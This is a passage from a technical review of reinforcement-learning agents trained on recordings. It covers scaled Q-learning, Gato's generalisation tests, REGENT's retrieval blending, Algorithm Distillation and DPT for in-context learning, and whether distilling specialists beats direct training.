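Methods that learn values can do the stitching that return conditioning can't. In the junction example, $Q$-learning first learns that turning right at the junction is worth 1. Its training target for each step includes the best value available from the next situation, so it then learns that walking from A to the junction is also worth about 1. It doesn't need a complete episode that contains both. It also averages over chance, so it values the gamble from the earlier example at 0.1.

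The action with the highest estimated value may be one that no one tried, in which case the estimate is only a guess. An agent that plays the game will find out by trying the action, but an agent that learns from recordings can't. *Conservative Q-learning* therefore adds a term to the loss that pushes down the values of actions missing from the recordings.

Lee and colleagues had tried this method, and it got no better with larger networks. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*, blamed the design of the network, since return conditioning had also scaled badly with that design. They switched to a different image-processing network, normalised its internal features and had it predict a distribution of returns instead of a single value. The last change alone raised the median score of their larger network from 59.5%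 to 98.9% of human level. They called the result scaled Q-learning and tested it on 40 Atari games, with two sets of DQN recordings:

| Recordings | Level of the recordings | Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Scaled Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth of each DQN's training | 51% | 30.6% | 77.8% |
| All of each DQN's training | 93.5% | 111.8% | 114.1% |

(All the figures are interquartile means of human-normalised scores.)

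With the full recordings, the two methods scored nearly the same, although scaled Q-learning used a network less than half the size. With only the early recordings, return conditioning scored well below the data it learned from, while scaled Q-learning scored more than 50% above it. One possible reason for return conditioning's low score, based on the theory, is that early training contains few high-return episodes.

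Scaled Q-learning uses the reward at every step of training, so it is reinforcement learning from recordings rather than imitation, and the recordings don't have to come from an expert. Like Lee and colleagues, the researchers were able to do only one run for their main experiments. The most impressive score in the table, 77.8%, is far above the 51% of the early recordings but below the 93.5% average for the DQNs' whole training, so the student almost certainly didn't match what those DQNs later achieved by playing.

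## Do the students cope with tasks they were not trained on?

A student can usually handle small variations on its training tasks but usually fails on tasks that are really new. Researchers test students on a new task with no help, with demonstrations of the task in the input while the weights stay fixed (in-context adaptation), or after further training on a small set of recordings of the task (*fine-tuning*).

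An untrained network can learn a task by behaviour cloning if it has enough recordings. A good score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the earlier training helped unless a network trained from scratch on the same recordings did worse.

### Unfamiliar blocks

Gato's main test without help is *Skill Generalization*, the same red-on-blue stacking task on the real robot, but with five sets of block shapes that are missing from the training data. Reed and colleagues ran 200 attempts with each set and compared the results with published figures for the same kind of stacking-only network as before:

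| Set of blocks | Gato | Stacking-only network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5% | 23% |
| 2 | 33% | 39.3% |
| 3 | 50.5% | 39.3% |
| 4 | 76.5% | 77.5% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 66% |
| Average | 50.2% | 49% |

Gato's average has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so its lead of 1.2 points could easily be chance. The two students had averaged 75.6% and 74.6% on familiar shapes, so each succeeded about a third less often on unfamiliar ones. The comparison is rough for Gato, because the test on familiar shapes used an earlier version of it. If training on hundreds of other tasks had taught Gato something general about handling objects, one would expect its success rate to fall less than the specialist's.

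The test is also mild, since the arm, cameras and goal are the same as in training and only the shapes differ.

### A demonstration in the input

Reed and colleagues hoped that Gato could learn a new task from a demonstration in its prompt, the way language models learn from examples. In their early tests in new environments, the demonstration made no significant difference.

They blame the short context window, which holds only about a third of a second of a twenty-second stacking episode. Attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the window roughly quadruples the computation.

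A short prompt may be enough for Gato to identify a familiar task, but to learn an unfamiliar one it would need a prompt that shows the whole method. Gato hardly ever received a complete demonstration, so its failure on unfamiliar tasks doesn't show that a network of this kind can't learn from demonstrations.

### Fine-tuning on four held-out tasks

So Reed and colleagues tried fine-tuning on four tasks whose data they had kept out of pretraining: swinging up a pole on a cart (from the DM Control Suite), Meta-World's assembly task, an apple-collecting level of DM Lab, and the Atari game Boxing. To see which kind of pretraining helps with a new task, they pretrained separate networks on all of Gato's data, on data from the new task's own domain, and on text and images alone. A fourth network had no pretraining. They then fine-tuned each network on a limited number of demonstrations of a single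 task. To save computation, they used networks of 364 million weights, less than a third of Gato's size.

| Held-out task | All data | Same domain only | Text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | best | second best | no better than scratch |
| Assembly | best, by a smaller margin | second best | worse than scratch |
| DM Lab apples | no better than same domain only | close to the maximum reward of 19 | better than scratch |
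| Boxing | worse than scratch | worse than scratch | worse than scratch |

Training on related tasks helped with three of the four held-out tasks. Adding data from all the other domains helped with two, the pole and assembly tasks, where the agent's input is numbers describing the physical state rather than images. Several of Gato's other domains also consist of simulated bodies with that kind of input, so the gain may have come from them rather than from Atari or web text. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because the "all data" network was trained on every other domain at once.

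Training on text and images did help with DM Lab. Reed and colleagues suggest that its 3D scenes look natural enough to give a network trained on captioned photographs a head start.

On Boxing, the network with no pretraining seemed to do better than any of the others, even though Gato's data included 79 other Atari games. Reed and colleagues think Boxing's screen looks too different from the rest of the data. They also cite earlier experiments in which transfer between randomly chosen Atari games was difficult because the games differ in their visuals, controls and strategy. Starting from Parisotto and colleagues' student had sped up learning on three of seven new games, but the further training used reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations.

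Four tasks, only one of them an Atari game, are limited evidence about new tasks in general or about Atari games. The scoring was also generous, because each network's result was the highest moving average of its test scores at any point during fine-tuning. Finding that peak requires repeatedly testing the agent in the environment. All the networks had this advantage, so it affects the scores more than the ranking.

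### Fine-tuning the stacking robot

The robot results look much better. Reed and colleagues fine-tuned Gato on recordings of another agent, the expert, stacking the unfamiliar blocks. After only ten episodes, Gato stacked as well as the expert, both in simulation and on the real robot. With 100 or 1,000 episodes it outperformed the expert. With 5,000 its performance fell slightly but stayed close to the expert's.

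The expert was not very hard to beat, since it was itself a generalist that had learned to stack other shapes. Gato probably outperformed it because, for this experiment, Reed and colleagues stopped discarding failed episodes and used return conditioning instead.

Larger networks also generally needed fewer episodes, and the one with 79 million weights was clearly worse than the others. The 364-million-weight network overfitted when it had only one episode to learn from, which lowered its score.

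In a harder experiment, the robot had to stack the blue block on the green one, although every stacking episode in Gato's pretraining data showed red going on blue. People recorded 500 demonstrations with a 3D mouse, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes of robot time. The blocks were set 1, the hardest set in the table above, whose shapes were not in the pretraining data either. After fine-tuning, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts on the real robot. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. It consistently moved towards the blue block and sometimes put it on the green one, but almost never left a stable stack.

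The improvement from 0.5% to 60% shows that pretraining helped enormously, but not which part of it was responsible. Gato had trained on about 400,000 episodes of the same kind of stacking, most of them simulated, and on hundreds of unrelated tasks. The obvious comparison would be a network pretrained only on the stacking episodes, which might have done just as well. Reed and colleagues also improved the result by adding simulated blue-on-green demonstrations, which made up about a tenth of the fine-tuning samples, so the 500 human demonstrations weren't the only new data.

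### New Atari games with more data

Lee and colleagues gave their return-conditioned network a fairer test on Atari. They held out five games of different kinds: Alien and Ms. Pac-Man (mazes), Pong (following a ball), Space Invaders (shooting upwards) and Star Gunner (shooting sideways). They then fine-tuned the network on a million steps of recorded play, 1% of the 100 million steps recorded for each of the other games. A million steps is about 18 hours of play at fifteen decisions a second.

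They say the network adapts to these games rapidly and from very little data. That is fair compared with training from scratch by reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning ran for 100,000 updates of 256 four-step sequences, so the network went over every recorded step about a hundred times. The recordings also came from a DQN already trained on the new game. If a generalist is meant to avoid training a specialist for each new task, this procedure doesn't yet achieve that.

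RoboCat learns a new manipulation task by fine-tuning on demonstrations, then practises it to collect more recordings, which are added to the data for training a new version of the whole network. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024) point out in *REGENT* that this takes many cycles of fine-tuning, data collection and training from scratch. Because the new task becomes one of the training tasks, this approach solves the practical problem but gives little evidence of what the network can do when it first attempts an unfamiliar task.

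### Looking up the nearest demonstration

Sridhar and colleagues asked how much of this machinery a new task needs. They started with a rule that requires no training, which they call *Retrieve and Play*. It stores a few demonstrations of the new task. At each step, it finds the recorded state most similar to the current one and repeats the action the expert took there.

For a robot arm, "most similar" means the smallest distance between two lists of sensor readings. For Atari, the program first converts the screens into lists of 512 numbers with a standard image network trained on photographs, so the rule relies on some earlier training, but none on games. The rule differs from replaying a recording because, if the arm drifts off course, the next lookup starts from where the arm is now and may pick a moment from a different demonstration.

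They compared the rule with JAT on tasks that neither had trained on. They trained two versions of JAT themselves. One learned from 14.5 million recorded steps, and the other from the full public dataset, which is five to ten times as large. (They label both "JAT/Gato", but Gato itself isn't public, so its performance on these tasks is unknown.)

The main averages cover five Meta-World tasks, such as closing a box and locking a door, and three Atari games. The number of demonstrations ranged from 25 to 100 in Meta-World and from roughly 10,000 to 25,000 steps in Atari. As expert-normalised scores, JAT's averages were:

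| How JAT faced the new tasks | Trained on 14.5 million steps | Trained on the full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| Nearest recorded states in its input | 16.5% | 12.9% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| Light fine-tuning of a few added parameters | 6.3% | 14.3% |

Retrieve and Play averaged 47.3%.

Sridhar and colleagues say that even this simple rule beat every fine-tuned version of JAT, which is true on average but not on every task. On Meta-World's hand-insert task, JAT with the full dataset and light fine-tuning scored 58% with 50 demonstrations and 63% with 75, while the rule scored 54% and 56%.

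The fine-tuning procedure may also have limited JAT's performance. It updated all the weights in three passes over the demonstrations at a tenth of the original learning rate, settings meant to keep JAT from forgetting what it knew. An ordinary network trained from scratch, also for only three passes, scored 0.4%, which looks more like the result of too little training than too little data. Lee and colleagues' fine-tuning was far more intensive.

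The smaller of the two JATs performed poorly even on tasks it had trained on. It averaged 28% on the Meta-World training tasks and 13% on the Atari ones, while Gallouédec and colleagues reported 63% and 31% for their JAT. (These training averages are approximate because the published results give identical scores to several pairs of tasks with similar names, such as "sweep" and "sweep-into", which looks like a bookkeeping mistake.) The version trained on the full dataset should be closer to the original, and it also failed on most of the new tasks. The finding therefore still holds, but the size of the gap is probably partly due to how Sridhar and colleagues trained and tuned the baselines.

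### Adding a trained network

REGENT combines the lookup rule with a transformer of about 139 million weights. At each step, the program retrieves the 19 recorded states closest to the current one and puts them in the network's input, closest first, along with their recorded rewards and actions. The network then predicts an action.

This avoids Gato's problem with long demonstrations, because the input contains only the relevant moments. Sridhar and colleagues trained the network in the same way on 145 environments, each time retrieving from other demonstrations of the same environment, to teach it to use retrieved examples. They stopped after one pass over the data because further training made the network worse at learning from its input.

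The final choice blends the network's prediction with the lookup rule's action:

$$\pi_{\text{REGENT}} = e^{-\lambda d}\,\pi_{\text{R\&P}} + \left(1 - e^{-\lambda d}\right)\pi_\theta .$$

Here $\pi_{\text{R\&P}}$ is the lookup rule, $\pi_\theta$ is the network's output, $d$ is the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded one, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda = 10$. If the current state exactly matches a recorded one, $d = 0$ and the output comes entirely from the lookup rule. The rule's weight falls to 37% at $d = 0.1$, 5% at $d = 0.3$, and under 1% at $d = 0.5$.

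Suppose that in an Atari game with 18 moves, the nearest demonstration says "left", while the network gives "left" a probability of 0.3 and "right" 0.5. In discrete games the rule itself becomes less certain with distance. At $d = 0.1$ it gives "left" about 0.91 and shares the rest equally among the other moves. The blend is then

$$0.37 \times 0.91 + 0.63 \times 0.3 \approx 0.52$$

for "left" and about 0.32 for "right", so the demonstration wins. At $d = 0.3$ the figures are about 0.32 and 0.48, and the network wins.

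REGENT averaged 60.2% on the eight new tasks without fine-tuning, 13 points above the lookup rule. Fine-tuning it on the same demonstrations raised the average only to 63.3%.

The average combines very different results on the robot arm and the games. REGENT's scores work out at about 74% on the Meta-World tasks and 37% on Atari, and most of the Atari figure comes from Ms. Pac-Man. With the largest set of demonstrations, REGENT scored 86% on Ms. Pac-Man, 25% on Pong and 9% on Alien. On JAT's scale, 25% on Pong is a return of about −10, which means REGENT lost by about ten points.

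Sridhar and colleagues made the Atari tests harder than the recordings by having the game randomly repeat the previous move 5% of the time. Without this, an agent could do well in a deterministic game by replaying one recording.

### How much does the network contribute?

When Sridhar and colleagues removed the interpolation, which they call "key to REGENT", and used only the transformer, it played unfamiliar environments no better than a random agent. The transformer had been trained to use retrieved examples in 145 environments, but it couldn't use them on its own in a new one.

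How to interpret this result depends on whether Sridhar and colleagues also retrained the network without the blending. A network trained with the blending only has to learn when to depart from the nearest demonstration, and they suggest that this easier job is why it transfers. Such a network would naturally do badly if they removed the blending after training. If they retrained it without the blending and it still failed, that would be stronger evidence that pretraining on many tasks hadn't taught it to copy an unfamiliar demonstration.

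REGENT also comes with a theoretical guarantee, though it is a weak one. For an episode of $H$ steps, the student falls short of the expert by at most

$$\min\left\{H,\; H^2\left(1 - e^{-\lambda d^I}\right)\right\},$$

where $d^I$ is the distance between the demonstrations and the most isolated state, the one farthest from any recording. More demonstrations shrink $d^I$, which fits the finding that scores generally rose with more of them. But with $\lambda = 10$ and $H = 100$, the bound says something useful only if every possible state lies within about 0.001 of a recorded one. The researchers also scale distances so that the largest 5% or so count as 1. Some state in almost any environment will be that far away, and the bound is then $H$, the entire return.

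### New levels and new games in Procgen

Putting whole demonstrations in the input can work better than it did for Gato. The multi-trajectory transformer (MTT), which another group introduced in 2023, learned from sequences of several complete episodes of Procgen, a set of arcade games with computer-generated levels. It then faced new Procgen games with demonstrations in its input and no fine-tuning. Sridhar and colleagues compared a Procgen version of REGENT with MTT's published results, using four demonstrations of each new game. The figures are raw returns:

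| New game | MTT | Retrieve and Play | REGENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninja | 4.1 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Climber | 1.9 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Plunder | 2.5 | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| Jumper | 4.7 | 4.0 | 5.4 |

MTT had 310 million weights and trained on 10,000 levels of each game, while REGENT had 116 million weights and trained on between 63 and 1,565 levels. Yet the lookup rule beat MTT on three of four games.

Sridhar and colleagues point out a flaw in their comparison. MTT's input grows with every step it plays, so its developers had to stop each episode after 200 steps to limit the computation. Some of the games last longer than that, which may be why MTT scored close to random on them.

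REGENT also played new levels of the games it had trained on, which is easier than playing a new game but harder than playing a familiar level. In Bigfish, its return rose from 11.3 with two demonstrations to 22.7 with twenty, compared with 25.7 on levels it had trained on. In Caveflyer, it scored 7.1 with twenty demonstrations and 7.7 on familiar levels. So a student can come close to its usual performance when the rules of the game stay the same and it has good examples to consult.

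Other methods for in-context adaptation, some of which have the student copy whole learning histories, mostly handle new goals within one environment. According to Sridhar and colleagues, these methods can't handle changes in what the agent observes, which controls it has and how the environment responds.

### New bodies and long games

Sridhar and colleagues held out twelve environments, and REGENT did well on only some of them. The 60.2% average leaves out four.

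Every method tested had trouble with Space Invaders and Star Gunner, whose episodes last about ten times as long as Pong's. A longer game gives the agent more time to drift into situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

The other two are simulated bodies from MuJoCo, the half-cheetah and the one-legged hopper. REGENT averaged 0.8% on them, essentially random play, while the lookup rule alone, Retrieve and Play, averaged 16.4%, so adding the network made the results worse. The likely reason is that an unstable body quickly moves into states far from any recording, where the blending formula relies on the network, which has never controlled such a body. Adding these two tasks to the other eight lowers REGENT's average to about 48% and the lookup rule's to 41%, which cuts the benefit of the trained network by nearly half.

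Fine-tuning with 100 demonstrations raised REGENT to 34% on the half-cheetah and 12% on the hopper, while the better of the two fine-tuned JATs on each task reached 3% and 5%. The untrained lookup rule still did better on the hopper, at 25%. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that training on a wider variety of bodies would help, and that longer games need better retrieval.

### Is Gato more general than its collection of experts?

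Researchers argued about this as soon as Gato came out. Sceptics said that storing all the experts on a disk, with a small program to pick the right one, would give much the same abilities, and that a prompt does the job of that program. A new task would still require a person to collect recordings and run the fine-tuning, which they could equally do with a stored expert. Since nobody can build a Gato without the recordings, the relevant comparison is with fine-tuning the expert whose task is closest to the new one. The experiments on the four held-out tasks don't include this comparison.

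Gato isn't obviously a compact way to store the experts either. A DQN for one Atari game has between one and two million weights, so several hundred of them would fit in the space of Gato's 1.18 billion. (The experts behind Gato's data were probably larger than that.)

Defenders replied that the experts aren't always available. The recordings may come from people, from a search program too slow to run in practice, or from an agent that has since been deleted. An expert may also depend on information that exists only in a simulator, as the BabyAI bot does.

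This is a good argument for cloning, but it doesn't require a single network for every task, because one could clone each unavailable expert separately and keep the clones on disk. *Transfer*, where learning one task makes a network better at another, would justify a single network. Defenders expected transfer to grow with more tasks and larger networks, and were not surprised that a network of Gato's size showed little. Sceptics answered that nearly everything improves with scale, and that the same computation might be better used on a smaller range of related tasks.

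Gato's results mostly support the sceptics. Training on related data helped with three of the four held-out tasks, but adding the rest of the data didn't help on DM Lab or fix the poor transfer to Boxing. Training on all the data did give the best result on both the pole and assembly tasks, so the sceptics exaggerated when they described the transfer results as almost entirely negative.

Gato's internal activations don't settle the question. Reed and colleagues took activations from halfway through the network for 11 tasks, averaged them over short stretches of play and plotted them in two dimensions. Each task formed its own cluster, with related tasks nearby, and the held-out pole task landed next to another task from the DM Control Suite. The plot fits some sceptics' guess that Gato first recognises the task and then runs a largely separate behaviour for it. It would also fit a network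 that shares a great deal between tasks, since inputs that look different will usually produce different activations either way.

The lookup rule from *REGENT* resembles the disk of experts that the sceptics imagined, except that it retrieves single moves instead of whole policies. It did better than JAT on most of the new tasks. But Sridhar and colleagues found that adding a network trained on other environments raised the rule's average by 13 points on the robot-arm tasks and three Atari games. So some of what the network learned elsewhere carried over, as long as it had demonstrations of the new task to look up.

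## What does a student learn when it copies an agent's whole training history?

A student can learn to improve by trial and error, at least on tasks that closely resemble its training tasks. Most of the students described so far needed demonstrations or further training for a new task. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to build one that needed neither. They recorded reinforcement-learning agents from their first random moves until they became skilled, and trained a transformer to predict each next action in these *learning histories*. They call the method *Algorithm Distillation* because the student copies a way of learning.

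The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \ln P_\theta\!\left(a^{(n)}_t \mid h^{(n)}_{t-1},\, o^{(n)}_t\right),$$

where $o_t$ is the current observation and $h_{t-1}$ contains the earlier observations, actions and rewards of training run $n$. This is ordinary behaviour cloning. It differs from Gato's training in that the history runs across several episodes and includes the rewards. It also keeps the weak early episodes, which Gato's filter discarded.

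The agent in each recording improved over its run, so a network can predict the agent's next action accurately only if it also predicts the improvement. If the last few episodes in the input each went slightly better than the one before, the next action probably comes from a slightly better policy again.

### A room with a hidden goal

One of the test environments, Dark Room, is a 9 by 9 grid. The agent starts each episode in the centre and has 20 steps, each of which moves it one cell or leaves it in place. It observes only its own position. One cell is the goal, and the agent gets a reward of 1 when it is there and 0 otherwise.

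Suppose the goal is three cells to the right of the centre and two up. In its first episode the student has no history in its input, so its best prediction is a mixture of what agents with different goals did, and it wanders. In the third episode it happens to step on the goal and receives a reward of 1. In the recordings, agents that found a reward in some cell returned to it more and more often, so the student's predicted actions now shift toward moving right and up. Each better episode enters its input, so the likely continuation is a still better one. Eventually, without any change to its weights, the student walks to the goal in five steps and stays there.

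A student trained only on expert episodes sees every expert walk straight to the goal, so it has no example of what to do after walking somewhere and finding nothing. Laskin and colleagues gave such a student the same long context as the student trained on full histories and included rewards in its input, so it had more information than Gato. In Dark Room, its return still stayed flat or fell.

They ran the comparison in several environments where the student has to discover a hidden fact:

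| Environment | Hidden fact | Agent that made the recordings | Result of copying its learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten slot machines | which ones pay | UCB, a standard exploration rule | nearly as good as UCB |
| Dark Room | goal cell | A3C | level with RL² |
| Dark Room Hard, 17 by 17 cells, one reward per episode | goal cell | A3C | level with RL² |
| Key-to-Door, 9 by 9 cells | cells of a key and a door | A3C | level with RL² |
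| Watermaze, a 3D pool seen as images | position of a platform | DQN | within 13% of RL² |

(A3C is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that runs many copies of an agent in parallel. RL² trains a network with memory directly on its rewards over several episodes, and Laskin and colleagues used its score after a billion steps as a rough upper limit.)

Both students started with recordings of policies ranging from nearly random to nearly expert. The student trained only on expert play roughly matched the level of play in the recordings. The student trained on whole training histories improved on every policy until it was close to optimal, and got there sooner when the starting policy was better.

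The student also learned in fewer steps than the agents it copied, partly because the A3C copies shared what they learned. The log of any one copy shows progress that the other 99 helped to produce, and a student trained on single logs learns to make that progress from its own experience alone. Dropping episodes has a similar effect. When the researchers kept only every tenth episode from runs of a single A3C agent, shortening each history from 2,000 episodes to 200, the student learned much faster than the agent had. The original agents still reached a slightly higher final score.

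### How much history, and how many tasks

The student showed some improvement when its context held about one episode, and its learning was near-optimal when the context held two to four. Laskin and colleagues name Dark Room as the test environment in their text but Key-to-Door in the figure caption. Episodes in these environments last only 20 or 50 steps. Two to four of Gato's Atari episodes would take 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, far more than its context window holds.

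When the window is full, the program drops the oldest steps. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) identifies this as the method's bottleneck because it leads to inconsistent or poor decisions in complex environments where much earlier events matter.

The student also needs many training tasks. Key-to-Door has 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of key and door. Students trained on 1, 9 or 18 of them did not improve on new combinations, and students trained on 37 to 151 improved somewhat. The best students had trained on 1,212 and 2,424 combinations, or 18% and 37% of the total. This suggests that the student learns a general procedure only when there are too many tasks for memorising to work well.

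### Predicting the best action instead

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Jonathan Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) changed the training target. Its Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) receives recorded steps from a task and a query state, and learns to predict the best action in that state. The recorded steps can come from any agent, including one that moves at random.

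If the input shows an agent wandering around Dark Room and crossing the goal once, Algorithm Distillation trains the student to predict what a learning agent would do next, which may be slightly better wandering. DPT trains the student to walk straight to the goal. On 20 held-out goals in a room of 10 by 10 cells, DPT averaged a return of 61.5 when its input contained only random play, which averaged 1.1. Algorithm Distillation did well when given expert play, but it did worse than DPT when given random play.

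DPT's training labels have to come from a policy that has solved each training task, but Lee and colleagues found that the policy need not be optimal. They trained a PPO agent on each of 80 goals and took both the labels and the recorded steps from those agents. DPT did about as well as with optimal labels and beat Algorithm Distillation. Since both methods used the same data, DPT's advantage seems to come from its training target.

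DPT also explores, although no part of its training asks it to. On slot-machine problems it matched the standard algorithms designed for exploration. The reason is that an input with little information leaves many tasks possible, and the network's prediction averages over them:

$$P(a \mid s, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\, \pi^*_\tau(a \mid s).$$

Here $D$ is the recorded data, $\tau$ a possible task and $\pi^*_\tau$ the best policy for that task. Suppose a student with no data starts in the middle of a corridor that has a goal at one end. Half of the possible experts would go left and half right, so the student picks a side at random. If it goes left and finds no goal, the data for the next episode rule out that end, so it goes right.

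In the first episode, after one step to the left, the two experts still disagree about where to go, so the student picks at random again and may go back and forth in the middle. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues analyse a modified student that also receives its own earlier actions in the episode, as if an expert had chosen them. An expert whose goal was on the right would never have stepped left, so the student keeps going left. Ortega and colleagues call this kind of inference self-delusion, but here it helps by making the student commit to one guess for a whole episode. When the episode ends, only its results count as evidence.

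Lee and colleagues prove that the modified version is equivalent to *posterior sampling*, a well-understood method that picks one possible task in proportion to its probability and plays the best policy for it. The proof assumes that the network has learned the training distribution exactly, and that the actions in the recorded data depended only on what the agent had observed, with no inside knowledge of the task. For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the total return lost over $K$ episodes is then on average at most of the order of

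$$C\,H^{3/2}\,S\,\sqrt{AK}.$$

The loss per episode therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$. The factor $C$ caps how many times more common any task is in testing than it was in pretraining. A task that never occurred in pretraining makes that ratio infinite, so the bound doesn't cover it. The theorem doesn't explain why DPT reached held-out goals in practice.

### Scaling up to many kinds of task

A grid room is a long way from Gato's range of environments. Vintix was the first attempt to train Algorithm Distillation across several domains, and Polubarov and colleagues avoided the cost of recording 87 real training runs by faking the histories. At each step they mixed the expert's action with random noise $u$,

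$$a = (1-\epsilon)\,\pi_{\text{expert}}(s) + \epsilon\, u,$$

and lowered $\epsilon$ gradually from 1 to 0. If the expert's torque is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, the recorded torque is −0.4 at the start, 0.2 halfway and 0.8 at the end. The resulting sequence looks like an agent getting better.

But a real learner improves because of the rewards it receives, whereas the improvement in a noise-made history follows a schedule regardless of reward, and the actions reveal the expert's knowledge of the task from early on. A student could therefore predict them fairly well by working out the task from past actions. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared students trained on real and noise-made histories in a version of Dark Room with safety costs. The students trained on noise-made histories failed to generalise to unfamiliar settings, which the paper attributes to the artificial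 histories. This was one small environment, so the result doesn't show how much such histories would hurt students elsewhere.

Vintix takes in 8,192 steps at a time, enough for about 80 Meta-World episodes. After practice episodes, it nearly matched its experts on the training tasks. It also coped with modest changes, such as gravity 10% stronger or weaker, though it needed more episodes to adapt. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that it is "not yet capable" on new tasks. It partly succeeded at some, reaching 47% of the expert's level at unlocking a door in Meta-World and 31% at one of the two-handed tasks. It was no better than random at picking an object from a bin, and worse than random at handling a kettle.

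This pattern suggests that much of Vintix's improvement comes from recognising which of the 87 training tasks it faces. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) similarly distinguishes between memorising, identifying the system and learning from context, and calls the distribution of training histories the critical design choice.

*Vintix II* kept the noisy recordings as context but switched to the DPT target, the expert's noiseless action. Its network of 928 million weights trained on 209 tasks from ten domains, including building control and driving. The researchers held out 46 other tasks. Given 2,500 steps of demonstrations, the student reached 102%, 78%, 92% and 100% of the expert's level on the held-out tasks in four of the domains. On the held-out Meta-World tasks, it beat the first Vintix by 63 points and REGENT, which looks up demonstrations step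 by step, by 8.2.

Without demonstrations, the student did about as well in eight of the ten domains. It may have learned from reward, or familiar behaviour may already have suited the new tasks. On training tasks in four domains, the student nearly matched the expert from its first episode, so it had little left to learn. Meta-World's training tasks provided a better test, because the researchers kept the goal position fixed across episodes and used positions the student hadn't trained on. It averaged 85% on these without demonstrations.

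*Vintix II* also presents as evidence of posterior sampling that the student's choices narrow as its input grows from nothing to 500 demonstration steps, but a student that merely copied the demonstrations would narrow its choices too. The theorem doesn't apply here either, because the noisy recordings contain the expert's inside knowledge. The researchers say the student's ability to explore remains limited. The student also can't work in an entirely new domain, because each domain, a group of tasks with the same inputs and controls, has its own input and output layers.

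### Transfer between robot tasks

*One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines why one set of weights might work across different tasks. It studies a smaller problem, estimating how much future reward to expect from each state under a fixed policy. It shows that each transformer layer can carry out one round of the kind of value update that DQN uses in training. Suppose the input records a step from A to B with no reward, then a step from B to the end with a reward of 1. If rewards count for 10% less with each step of delay, the first layer can give B a value of 1, and the second can give A a value of 0.9.

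The layers spread each update to similar states, and a fixed temperature $\delta$ sets how sharply similarity falls off. The researchers trained on one of five Meta-World tasks at a time and measured the error in the value estimates on the others. Training on one of four tasks (two kinds of pick-and-place, placing an object on a shelf and sliding a plate) generally reduced the error on the other three, but the error on Button-Press diverged. Training on Button-Press didn't help with the rest. The four tasks work well with $\delta = 10$, while Button-Press needs 2.5, which fits the researchers' explanation that Button-Press requires a different notion of similarity. However, they also trained on Button-Press with a learning rate a hundred times lower, so the temperature may not be the only reason this training didn't help with the other tasks.

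The researchers did not use these estimates to control a robot arm. They built the attention weights by hand, trained only a scaling factor, and measured errors only near the start of episodes. The result shows that a transformer could compute values from the rewards in its input, and when that computation should transfer. It does not show that Algorithm Distillation or DPT produces a network that does this. For evidence from actual behaviour, He and colleagues cite a 2023 workshop paper by Kirsch and others, in which a transformer trained only on variations of a four-legged body adapted to other simulated bodies.

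### Does the student seek reward?

In Dark Room, the student behaves as if it has learned to use the rewards in its input. It observes only its position, and the same position can be the goal in one run but not in another, so it couldn't reliably return to the right cell without using those rewards.

The slot machine results show that the student learned more than a fixed preference for certain machines. The odd-numbered machines were more likely to pay out 95% of the time in training, and the even-numbered ones were in testing. A student that had only learned to favour odd numbers would have done badly, but the one trained by Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as UCB. RL², which had trained on reward directly, did well on the training arrangement and failed on the reversed one.

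Laskin and colleagues also show that the network attends to steps from several earlier episodes. This is weaker evidence, because the network can attend to a step without that step changing its action. They don't report a run with the rewards removed or shuffled, which would be the most direct control. That control would be even more useful for Vintix, whose student could often identify the task from other clues.

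The student also learns to explore. In Dark Room Hard, it has to search 289 cells for a single reward per episode, and nearly all the rewards in its input are zero. Because the student is trained by cloning, both its searching and its preference for reward come from the agents it copied.

Most of the new tasks in these experiments put the goal in a new place in a room where the student has trained on many other goal locations. The goal also stays in place throughout each test run, so the runs don't show whether a student that has found it would start searching again if the reward there stopped. The survey suggests that a student may learn to adapt to such changes if its training histories include them, and that anyone filtering those histories should keep the moments when old experience stopped being valid.

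## Is copying specialists better than training one agent on every task by reinforcement learning?

In recent comparisons, copying specialists has usually worked better than direct reinforcement learning on every task, but mainly when the student also learned from its own play. Students that learned only from the specialists' recordings did worse than agents trained directly by reinforcement learning in most of the tests. The margins are often small, and copying involves extra training because the specialists have to be trained first.

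Direct training has improved since the joint DQNs of 2015, so the comparison needs newer evidence. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tried both routes on the same tasks. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAgent*, trained a model to operate computer programs. Liu, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, trained one to direct two simulated robots, with a method they call Robo-MOPD. Adalibieke and colleagues tried both routes on their robot hand. The success rates were:

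| Study | Direct reinforcement learning on all tasks | Copying recordings only | Copying, plus learning from the student's own play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, five programs | 30.6% | 27.9% | 34.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, average of two robots | 56.1% | 52.2% | 58.9% |
| Adalibieke and colleagues, unfamiliar movements | 43.0% | 62.2% | 89.0% |
| Adalibieke and colleagues, unfamiliar objects | 25.7% | 24.1% | 46.1% |

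The last column covers three different methods, and none of the studies reports an equal total amount of training for the two routes.

### One specialist per program

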